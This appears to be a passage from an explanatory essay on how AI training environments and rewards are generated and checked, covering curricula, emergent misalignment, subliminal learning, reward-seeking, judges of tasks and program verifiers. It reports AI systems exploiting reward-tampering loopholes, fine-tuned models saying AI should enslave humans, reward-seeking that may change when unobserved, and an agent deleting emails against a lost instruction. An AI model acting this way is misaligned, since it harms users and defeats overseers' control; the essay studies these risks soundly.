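Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses per prompt. They held the reward rule fixed and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no response had it at the start.

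They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, using prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked how much these swayed its answers. The formula closely matched the changes they measured over 100 rounds of training.

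This mathematics doesn't favour bad traits over good ones. A designer can inspect the tasks and the reward in advance, but would also need to know which responses the model tends to give, because the covariance depends on them too. Those tendencies depend on the model's earlier training, so two models can train on the same arithmetic problems and learn different habits.

### Models that set their own exercises

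This matters more when no person chooses the exercises. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one language model both invents short Python problems and solves them. It uses three kinds of problem, each built from a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and drops any result above 10:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and an input, such as 3, 7, 4, and has to predict the output, 6, 8.
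- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program.

The system runs each proposed program to check that it works, gives the same result every time and uses no forbidden operations. Running the code also provides the correct answer, so nobody has to grade the model's answers. The model gets a higher reward for proposing problems that it often gets wrong, but no reward for those it never solves.

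Nothing in these exercises is about people, politics or the model's own future, but a version built on Llama 3.1 once generated a passage, while working on a problem, about outsmarting both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The developers called this an "uh-oh moment". A single passage is weak evidence, because a pretrained model was trained on plenty of science fiction and can produce such sentences without acting on them.

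Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied the question more systematically. They use "misevolution" to mean a self-improving agent drifting in an unintended, harmful direction. Models they examined that were trained by the Absolute Zero method generally did worse on safety tests after training themselves than before. They also found problems in agents whose weights had not changed. Some became less safe as they built up a memory of past work, and others introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. This happened even in agents built on some of the best models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

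Self-training can make a model less safe even if the exercises teach it nothing harmful. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training on something else can weaken that behavior because nothing reinforces it. A designer could therefore certify every Python problem as harmless and still end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

Small environments can also reward bad habits directly if they contain a flaw. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small games, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In this case the tasks did teach the behaviour, and a careful reader of the rules might have spotted it.

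### Narrow data with broad effects

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's general character comes from fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave practically none. The misaligned answers included statements that AI should enslave humans.

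When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment disappeared, even though the assistant wrote the same insecure code. The code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the original examples fit a malicious assistant and the changed ones fit a helpful teacher. The model had already learned about both kinds of character in pretraining, and each set of examples made the matching one more likely. Soubki and colleagues propose trait hitchhiking as a mechanism for such effects.

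In another version, Betley and colleagues replaced the code with lists of numbers. The user asked the assistant to continue a sequence, and the answers contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on these lists also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, though mainly when the questions were formatted like the training examples. It would be hard to design a more restricted format than a short list of numbers, but someone who knew what the numbers stood for could have spotted the bad ones.

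Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They also generated numbers with a misaligned model and filtered out those with bad associations. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of their questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

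The effect largely depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Let the student have weights w, and let the teacher have weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. For an input x, the two models' outputs differ by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

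u = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · u = η |J(x)d|²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever x happens to be. The input could be a request for random numbers and the change d could be a fondness for owls. With a different starting model, J(x) is different and the guarantee is gone.

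This is a problem for restricted formats and equally for filters that judge training data by its meaning. A reviewer who reads every sequence will find nothing objectionable, because the sequences contain no statement about owls or harm. To prevent the effect, a developer would have to check the data's source as well as its content.

The subliminal learning result does not carry over directly to parameter lists, because the student in that setup is trained to reproduce the teacher's numbers. A maze agent learns from its own successes and failures in the maze that the 52 numbers define, and never reproduces the numbers themselves. The danger is greater in systems where one model learns by copying another's solutions, a method developers often use to save time and computing power.

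### A possible benefit of fewer environments

There is also an argument that narrow training is safer with respect to reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then acting on the answer. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model that decides not to fake its test results only because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour looks fine during training, but may change once it concludes that nobody is grading.

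Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

Suppose a developer can run a million attempts. With ten environments, the agent gets 100,000 attempts in each, which is plenty to learn the particular tricks that work there, but with 10,000 environments it gets only 100 in each. In every environment, though, the agent practices working out what the grader rewards, so it has the full million attempts to learn that habit.

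*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same idea, works this out in a toy model. Its equations resemble the replicator equation from biology. If p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, and a and b are the average rewards with and without it, the simplest version is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b).

Reward-seeking spreads whenever a is greater than b. The toy model also assumes that both approaches improve with practice, and that practice in one environment partly carries over to others. More environments then help reward-seeking win, provided it starts with some advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the alternatives. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

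The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that also thinks about reward. Readers raised further objections. One pointed out that if reward-seeking depends on the local skills anyway, a model may do better to work on those skills directly. Arithmetic also works across many environments, so a general strategy isn't necessarily worrying.

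If the prediction is right, designers face a tradeoff, because moving the coin around in CoinRun helped agents learn the intended goal. Variety within one game removes accidental cues such as the right-hand wall, but across thousands of games with different goals, one of the few constants is the presence of a source of reward. A designer might therefore want wide variation within each kind of task but a limited number of kinds.

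Experiments in 2026 have begun to measure reward-seeking in real models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) begin with the example of the coin that was always on the right. They used synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader wanted one thing and another party, such as its users, wanted something else, then observed whose preference it followed. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

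The finding may not hold for every model. In a course project published in December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models differ in many ways besides the range of their training tasks, so comparing them does not show why the results differed.

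Both studies compared models with more and less reinforcement learning. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would have to hold the amount of training fixed and change only the number of environments. *Physics of RL* outlines an experiment like this. Researchers would give a small model a slight tendency to reason about reward, train copies of it on single environments and on larger sets, and check whether a weaker initial tendency is enough to become dominant when the set is larger.

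## Environments written as code, and what parameter lists had prevented

POET only makes obstacle courses, so it can't supply thousands of different kinds of training environment. Writing each one by hand would take too long. Newer systems therefore have a language model write the environments as programs, which usually include the rules for what earns reward.

### From eight numbers to any program

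*Evolution through Large Models* (2022) explains the appeal of programs by contrasting them with earlier encodings, which each suited one part of a world. The network that draws terrain in Enhanced POET can describe any landscape, and the generator of Dennis and colleagues any maze, but neither offers an obvious way to add anything else. A program can describe a landscape, a maze, or a maze with a lake in the middle.

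Environments written as code still fit the formal definition of a parameterization. The parameter θ is the text of a program, and the fixed part of the system is the software that runs it. The generator can still pose only tasks in the image of the map, so the first premise of the safety argument holds. But the image now contains every environment the programming language can express, so the designer learns almost nothing about a task from knowing that it is in the image.

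Autoverse lies between these extremes. Its games take place on a grid, and each rule has the form "replace this pattern of tiles with that one". The system starts from a maze with four kinds of tile and three rules, which cover movement and eating food. It then mutates the starting map, the rules and the reward attached to each rule. One possible mutation turns a wall into food whenever the player pushes against it, so the player does best by eating the walls. Another could make red tiles give a reward in one game and a penalty in an otherwise identical one.

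The search in *Autoverse* favours games in which a simple planning program takes a long time to find the best solution. Most of the resulting games were chaotic, with most tiles changing at every step, and *Autoverse* reports that this makes a player's strategy hard to interpret. A designer can still be sure that every game takes place on a grid and has a single player who can only turn or step forward.

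The most expressive encoding would be what Clune called "Darwin Complete", meaning that it can create any possible learning environment. The name refers to the environments that made Darwinian evolution successful, which such an encoding could reproduce. Turing-completeness is a different property, because it concerns what can be computed inside a single environment. Minecraft is nearly Turing-complete, but its seed is far from Darwin-complete, since changing the seed only produces another landscape.

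Clune's own candidate in 2019 was a neural network that generates training data or, in theory, entire worlds. In an early test, one such network made images to teach a second network to read handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real digits, even though people could not recognize the images or tell what they taught. Clune's concern was the practical one that such networks might be too expressive to search.

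### How OMNI-EPIC invents a task

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues built with Clune, uses language models to make that search manageable. It trains a simulated robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, and each new task goes through seven steps:

1. **Archive.** The system stores every task it has tried, solved or not, as an English description and a program. The archive starts with three descriptions.
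2. **Proposal.** A language model receives a group of similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in English, which should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. **Code.** A language model turns the description into Python. One function sets up the world, another advances it, a third returns the reward and a fourth decides when the attempt ends. If the program fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
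4. **Interestingness.** A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. **Training.** A robot learns the task by reinforcement learning, usually starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. **Success test.** Another generated function checks whether the robot did what the description asked. (Human judges did not always agree with its verdicts.)
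7. **Revision.** If the robot failed, the language model changes the environment, for example by simplifying the world or rewriting the reward, and training resumes. After a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The fourth step replaces POET's numerical measure of novelty with a judgment about whether a task is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The "worthwhile" criterion is the closest any of the seven steps comes to checking for harm.

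Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training any robots, assuming that every task could be learned. None of the three starting descriptions included moving objects, but many of the generated tasks did. Some tasks involved kicking a ball past moving obstacles, delivering objects to containers, or crossing platforms that rose and fell, and some included buttons and levers. Clune had listed doors among the things POET could not make, but they now need only a few lines of code.

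The researchers then carried out five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe most fully, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. After robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. When a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

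Removing either the archive or the judgments of interestingness made the system's tasks much less varied. All the versions wrote Python, so code alone did not account for the variety.

Faldor and colleagues say OMNI-EPIC is not yet Darwin-complete, mainly because it writes code for a single physics simulator, PyBullet. Their experiments also used a fixed robot body and six fixed actions: doing nothing, moving forward or backward, turning left or right, and jumping. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the system could become Darwin-complete if it could write any code, including code that downloads, installs and modifies other simulators or creates new ones.

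Some of the same researchers have since gone back to a single game. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have language models write variations of Craftax, a survival game used as a research benchmark. They argue that earlier code-writing systems often discovered isolated behaviours that did not lead to anything larger. Their generated worlds serve as stepping stones for an agent learning to master one long game. As with POET, the restriction is meant to help the agent learn.

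### Generated offices and shops

Language-model agents mostly act by writing text and using software tools, so they need different environments from robots. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the environments that developers build for these agents. It distinguishes symbolic synthesis, which produces rules or code, from neural synthesis, in which a neural network acts as the environment. It associates code with reliability and neural networks with an unlimited supply of new situations.

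*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the symbolic method can go. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, a language model came up with 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks, a database to hold the state of the world, and tools that let an agent read and change the database. It also wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt at a task.

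The pipeline produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, for about $57 per hundred environments. Agents trained only in these environments improved on three outside benchmarks. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that DeepSeek had described, with its V3.2 model, a similar pipeline that created thousands of environments.

All 1,000 worlds store their state in the same type of database and let the agent act only by calling tools through a standard interface. In each one, a language model makes the final judgment on an attempt, using evidence from the generated checking code. Every task also begins with the user already signed in. The designers left out logins to focus the tasks on what each service does, and because a person typically handles the login in real use. But this omission may act as a cue, as the coin's position on the right did in CoinRun. An agent that has never seen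 a login page has had little practice recognizing the limits of its permission.

Guarantees are harder to establish for these worlds than for POET. The environments average 1,985 lines of generated code each, or about two million lines for the full set. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need 23 days to read them all, and each new set would have to be read as well.

Other systems leave different parts fixed. *EnvFactory* (2026) likewise generates databases and tools, and *ASTRA* (2026) generates Python environments in which explicit rules can check the result. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write web applications and involves people more closely in the reward. People fix the reward scale and supply the knowledge behind a list of requirements, while a language model judges each application. An application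 scores 0 if its code is invalid, 0.1 if it fails when run, and between 0.2 and 1 if it works, depending on how well it meets the requirements.

*SIMA 2* (2025) places its agent in existing 3D environments instead of generating new ones. Google's Gemini model sets the tasks and scores the attempts. A designer could know every detail of these environments without having a list of what the agent will learn to do in them.

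### Worlds drawn by a neural network

World models, which are neural networks that predict what an agent or player will see next, have no written rules to inspect. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world that people and agents can move through. The model generates 24 images per second, each based on the description, the earlier images and the latest action. The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character arriving.

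Its successor, Genie 4, adds sound and more realistic physics, according to the October announcement, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could use it from 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Google is also trying it as a simulator for robots. In one example on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini 4 Argon plans a task in steps and passes them to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs.

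In such a system, the network's learned weights and a limited set of controls are fixed. Sessions are also short, around a minute in Genie 4. The generator's "parameter" is any text a user types. A designer who wants to prove that walls stay solid has no rule about walls to check, and Google DeepMind warns that objects can shift or drift, especially as a simulation runs longer. An agent trained there could learn to exploit these mistakes, as Karl Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in their simulator.

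Genie keeps one of POET's protections. Its output is pictures and sound, which the computer shows or plays without carrying out any instructions they contain, so generating an image of someone deleting files does not delete any files.

| System | What the generator controls | What stays fixed | Who or what sets the reward | Does the computer run generated code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Eight numbers | Body, physics, kind of obstacle | Its designers | No |
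| Autoverse | Map, rules and rewards | Grid, game engine, player's moves | The generator | No, its engine applies the rules |
| OMNI-EPIC | World, reward and ending | Simulator, robot, six actions | The generator | Yes |
| Agent World Model | Database, tools, tasks and checks | Type of database, tool interface | Generated checks and a language model | Yes |
| Genie 3 and 4 | Everything the agent sees | Network weights, controls | Someone else, since the model does not deal in goals | No |

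### Rewards that no person wrote

POET used the same reward formula for every course, but in OMNI-EPIC each task has a formula of its own. One of the 200 tasks from the long run asks the robot to tidy a construction site. It has to put five bricks, five metal scraps and five planks into the right bins while a bulldozer and an excavator move around. These are the values in the generated code:

| Event | Reward |
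|---|---|
| Picking up a piece of debris | 1 |
| Putting a piece in the correct bin | 10 |
| Finishing and returning to the start | 100 |
| Colliding with a vehicle | −1 |

A robot that does everything perfectly earns a reward of 15 × (1 + 10) + 100 = 265. Delivering one brick earns 11, so a robot could hit the bulldozer ten times on the way and still have a net gain. If ignoring the vehicles saved enough time to finish the job, it could have more than a hundred further collisions and still gain overall. No robot trained on this task, since the long run only simulated learning. But a reward like this sets how much a collision counts, and no person chose that value.

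The generated reward at least penalizes collisions, which POET's hand-written reward did not. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about construction sites, so the rewards they generate may cover hazards that a programmer forgets. With POET's reward, however, a person had to check only one formula, and the result held for every course.

Generating rewards does not require generating worlds. Autoverse mutates its rewards in a small rule language, SIMA 2 scores attempts in games that people made, and Bolouri and colleagues had a language model write reward programs for a pole balanced on a cart. A developer could also let a model write elaborate worlds while keeping one fixed reward. Parameter lists prevented the generator from changing the reward only when the designers left the reward off the list.

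### Data and programs

When POET reads a stump height of 0.4, it draws a stump. The number has no other effect, because the code that reads it only builds terrain. A Python program does whatever its instructions specify, and a line or two inside a function called "reward" is enough to delete a file or open a network connection.

Becker and Gottschlich (2017) recognized this problem early in *AI Programmer*. Their system evolves programs by generating random ones, scoring their output and recombining the best. They warned that a program with disk access could overwrite critical system files, and that one with network access could flood a network or copy itself to other machines. A search for higher scores can produce such behaviour by accident. The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a similar case, in which an evolved program deleted its own target answers.

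Becker and Gottschlich therefore wrote their own interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions. It checks each instruction for danger, can simulate disk and network operations instead of performing them, and stops any program that exceeds a set number of instructions. The instruction limit avoids the halting problem, since nobody has to predict which programs would run forever.

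AI Programmer also shows that using numbers does not in itself provide the protection. It stores every program as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each standing for one of eight instructions. For example, 0.3 adds 1 to the current byte of memory, 0.8 begins a loop and 0.9 ends it. The loop repeats until the byte is zero, so the list 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 sets the byte to 1 and then repeats an empty loop forever. That list has fewer than half as many numbers as POET uses to describe a course.

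The software that reads a list determines whether the list is data or a program, and what a program can access. AI Programmer's language is Turing-complete, but its eight instructions only move along a strip of memory, change bytes, read input, print output and repeat. Like a redstone circuit, a program in this language can't delete a file unless someone adds an instruction for it.

A generator could therefore, in principle, express any computable environment without access to anything outside its interpreter. Faldor and colleagues suggest a path to Darwin-completeness that would require much more access, because downloading and installing simulators takes a network connection and permission to change software. Their path is also more practical, because it avoids rebuilding a physics engine out of eight instructions.

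There is a good case that the strongest protection parameter lists gave was that they could not act on the computer. This held for every value of θ, and a designer could confirm it in advance by reading the code that used the numbers, without predicting what agents would do. Box surfing, redstone computers and agents that ran past the coin were all unexpected results in simple worlds, but none of them made it possible to open a file through POET's eight numbers.

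The protection was also limited to keeping the generator from harming the computer. It did not cover the agent or what the agent learned. It could fail if the receiving program handled numbers badly, as when the tic-tac-toe network's enormous coordinates crashed its opponents in 1997. POET's maximum values guarded against such failures. The protection did not depend on a short parameter list, since Enhanced POET's terrain networks had it too.

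It is also the easiest protection to replace. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested their generated code in an isolated environment, and a sandbox that works properly can make a Python program as harmless to the computer as POET's stump-height parameter. But the sandbox must block every route from Python to the files and the network, whereas POET's terrain code had no such routes. Developers also have to remember to use it. Running POET without a sandbox adds little risk, but running OMNI-EPIC without one gives unreviewed code all the access of the developer's own account.

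A sandbox cannot replace the fixed reward. Suppose a robot learns on a simulated construction site that it loses one point for hitting a bulldozer and earns eleven for delivering a brick. Even if the sandbox is perfect, the robot can still act on that lesson when someone installs its policy in a real machine.

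## Checking what a task means: judges, rules and proofs

The robot on the construction site learns a bad lesson because of what its task rewards, so a developer could try to catch bad rewards directly. This approach, semantic control, limits tasks by what they require and reward, whatever their format. It would allow 2,000 lines of Python that describe a harmless game and block a single number that makes a walker kick people. If people or models can reliably judge what a task means, losing the short parameter lists matters much less.

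### Ways of controlling meaning

The simplest method is to fix the reward, as POET did, and let the generator vary everything else. The more the generator can vary, the less this helps, because what an agent learns from a reward depends on its environment. For example, a reward for reaching a marked square is harmless in an empty room, but if the generator puts simulated people in front of the square, a robot can learn from the same reward to push through them.

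Designers can also limit the terms used to define goals. XLand built every goal from four physical relations, so no goal could require persuasion or programming. But an agent could still satisfy "be near the opponent" by following the opponent or trapping it in a corner.

A person or a model could also judge every task. Sheth and colleagues suggest that people could choose which products an open-ended system builds on, and step in when something looks unsafe. Because people can't review everything, Sheth and colleagues propose layers of supervision, in which cheap monitors screen every product and refer worrying ones to more capable or more expensive reviewers.

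Developers can also write rules, such as a list of things that no task may reward. Sheth and colleagues expect such rules to prevent some kinds of failure but not all. They cite 2025 research suggesting that language models can judge compliance with a policy well if they reason enough first. But a rule works only while the model still has it. In one incident they describe, a user told an AI agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software discarded the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user could not stop it remotely.

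### Staying close to known safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues also propose two limits on how far an open-ended system can move at a time. One keeps exploration within a small distance, ε, of behaviour already known to be safe. In simple domains, a program can do this with a statistical model that estimates how safe a behaviour is and gives a margin of error. If the minimum acceptable score is 0.8, a behaviour scored at 0.9 ± 0.2 fails because its true score could be as low as 0.7, while one scored at 0.88 ± 0.05 passes.

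The result depends on which tasks count as "known". If the system adds every accepted task to the safe set, a chain of 100 tasks can end up 100ε from where it began, even if no single step is longer than ε. To prevent this drift, someone has to check a task properly before the system uses it as a new starting point.

The limit also depends on how the designer measures distance. Slightly widening a gap in an obstacle course changes the task only slightly, but a tiny change in a program's text can reverse its meaning. In the construction-site task, the robot gets a reward of −1 for hitting a vehicle. Deleting one character, the minus sign, would give it a point for every collision. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate novelty and risk in complex or language-based domains, but then the limit is only as good as that model's judgment.

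Their other proposal is a complexity budget, which caps how complex a product can be, or how much it can differ from the one before, so that people can understand it. Dropping the minus sign would fit within any such budget, since it makes the program shorter. The budget would still help a human reviewer, who can easily spot one changed character between two versions but might miss it among 2,000 new lines.

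### Why no procedure can judge every program

All of these methods are needed because no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is harmful. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, that some programs have and others don't.

The proof generalizes the earlier argument about whether a program will ever light a lamp. Suppose a program that does nothing lacks some property, such as deleting a file. For any program p, we can write a new program that first simulates p in isolation and then behaves like some program that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when p halts, so a procedure that correctly determined whether any given program has the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that does nothing has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite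 property.

Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without ever returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the actions a program performs. They then consider a guard that checks the output of a language model that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, any guard that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

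A guard that makes infinitely many errors can still err rarely, since it might make them only on texts that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum on a guard's average error. The theorem also allows a guard to be wrong in only one direction. For example, a guard that rejects everything it can't prove safe lets nothing harmful through, but it also rejects many safe programs.

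The theorem also stops applying when the programs are limited enough. If a limit on the number of steps each program takes can be calculated from its text, a checker can run the program and see what it does. But Amer and colleagues note that restricting the format helps only if it also limits what the programs compute. Becker and Gottschlich's AI Programmer, for example, writes programs in a Turing-complete language as lists of numbers between 0 and 1.

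Even where a check is possible in principle, it may be far too slow. The robot in OMNI-EPIC chooses among six actions at each step, so an attempt lasting 1,000 steps can unfold in 6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁷⁸, ways. No computer could try them all.

A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule without predicting what a program will do. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. For example, no procedure can tell from the text of every program whether it will open a network connection, but a monitor can block the connection when the program tries to open it. This works because an attempt to open a connection is easy to recognize. If the harm depends on the meaning of a message the program sends, the monitor has to judge the message, which may be as hard as judging the program.

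In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI models themselves to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a non-trivial standard of alignment. They argue for building models from components with proven properties, so that the guarantee comes from how the model is built.

Developers of task generators have a similar choice. They can let the generator write anything and judge the results approximately, or restrict what it can write enough that a computer can check them exactly.

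### How well models judge tasks

OMNI-EPIC shows that even a simple judgment, such as whether a robot succeeded at a task, can be hard. After the robot trains, code written by a language model makes this judgment. Faldor and colleagues compared the code's judgments with those of 50 people and found that they agreed 72.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They used generated code because models that could watch the robot directly were not yet accurate enough. The system dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

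Neither this test nor the system's judge of interestingness checks whether a task teaches something harmful, so the 72.7% is weak evidence of how well a model would judge that.

A more recent experiment, *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), deals with harm directly. It gave AI agents 110 ordinary office requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one case, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan. The request is legitimate, but the whole company can see the calendar, so an agent that writes the meeting's purpose in the entry does what the manager asked but also exposes the employee.

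Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions on all five attempts for 80 of the 110 tasks (72.7%), Claude Fable 5.1 for 41, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 26 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 10 (9.1%). The researchers began with tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted unsafely in two out of three runs and created more like them, so these numbers do not measure how often agents cause harm in normal office work.

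Someone reading only the requests would have little reason to reject them. The risk comes from details of the environment, such as who can see a calendar or whether two files described as duplicates match. In 91 of the 110 tasks, the request does not conflict with a safety boundary, and the harm comes from how the agent carries it out. For semantic control, a judge of tasks therefore needs to examine the environment as well as the instruction. Even then, the judge may approve a task that an agent performs badly.

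The benchmark also measured how well a model can recognize harm. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each attempt using a list of unsafe actions for that task and a full record of what the agent did. Three people then reviewed 300 attempts along with the model's verdicts. The model's verdicts matched the majority's 90.0% of the time, and pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average. That is close to human performance, although seeing the model's verdicts may have influenced the reviewers.

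The conditions also favoured the judge, because it was looking for known actions and could see what had already happened. A judge of newly generated tasks has to predict what might go wrong before any agent has tried them.

### What a good judge still lets through

Suppose that a generator writes 100,000 tasks, of which 1% are harmful. A judge misses 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones:

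| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 94,050 | 4,950 | 99,000 |

The judge is right 95% of the time but still lets 50 harmful tasks through. Open-ended searches can run much longer. Sheth and colleagues mention one that needed about a million iterations to find a useful result, and at that scale the same judge would let through about 500 harmful tasks.

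Sending the rejected tasks to a better reviewer would not catch the 50 harmful tasks, because the first judge has already accepted them. The reviewer would mostly rescue harmless tasks, which make up 84% of the rejections. If a second judge read every task and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, only two or three harmful tasks would get past both on average. But if the two judges are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 50.

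More harmful tasks can pass if the generator learns from what the judge accepts. OMNI-EPIC bases new tasks on earlier ones in its archive. Suppose that the next 100,000 tasks also include 1,000 harmful ones, but half of these are variations on harmful tasks that passed before, and the judge misses them for the same reason. All 500 variations pass, along with 5% of the other 500, for a total of 525. Building on accepted tasks is enough to repeat the judge's mistakes, even without any intent to deceive. Training the generator to produce tasks that the judge approves would probably increase the number further.

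So a miss rate measured on one batch of tasks may not hold for the next. Amer and colleagues make a related point about people who try to get around a guard. If such people account for a fraction α of uses and succeed with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. This bound does not depend on the guard's average error in ordinary use.

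A stricter judge can also reject useful training tasks. A construction site with moving vehicles looks more dangerous than an empty one, but a robot may need to train there to learn to avoid vehicles. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking harmless material can remove what people need to recognize a danger or fix a bad rule. Similarly, a judge that rejects any task depicting a hazard would remove the tasks robots need to learn to handle hazards.

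Judging tasks can still greatly reduce harm. In the example, it removed 950 of the first 1,000 harmful tasks, and no parameter list could do that for a generator that writes Python. But it gives an estimated error rate for one kind of generator, which is weaker than a limit that holds for every task.

### Programs that Linux checks before running

The other approach is to restrict programs enough that a computer can check the property that matters. Linux has done this for years with eBPF, which lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers use it for networking, security and monitoring. A program that writes to the wrong part of the kernel's memory could crash the computer or let an attacker take it over, so a component called the verifier examines every eBPF program before the kernel runs it.

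The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program for loops and unreachable instructions. It then follows every possible path from the first instruction, tracking what each storage location could contain. It records whether a value is a number or a memory address, and the smallest and largest values it could have.

Suppose a program reads a number between 0 and 255 and uses it as a position in a list of 100 items. The verifier rejects the program because position 200, for example, lies outside the list. If the programmer adds an instruction to stop whenever the number exceeds 99, the verifier narrows the range to 0 to 99 on the path that continues, and accepts the program. To save time, the verifier stops checking a path when it reaches an instruction it has already approved for a range of values that includes the current range.

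According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that a program uses memory safely, that its control flow is bounded, and that it finishes on every input. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the verifier also rejects some safe programs. In one of the paper's examples, a program writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first takes up u bytes, and the second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately, and each could be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates a possible total of 1,600 and rejects the program.

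Programmers spend time working around these rejections. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to popular eBPF projects because the verifier had rejected safe programs. Developers had to split one program into seven.

A program that the verifier accepts can also be wrong in ways the verifier does not check. For example, the verifier can confirm that a program copies text into a permitted area of memory, but not that it copies the right amount. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of bug that pass the verifier, and nine individual bugs of these kinds in real programs. Developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of the nine individual bugs.

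### How the verifier has failed

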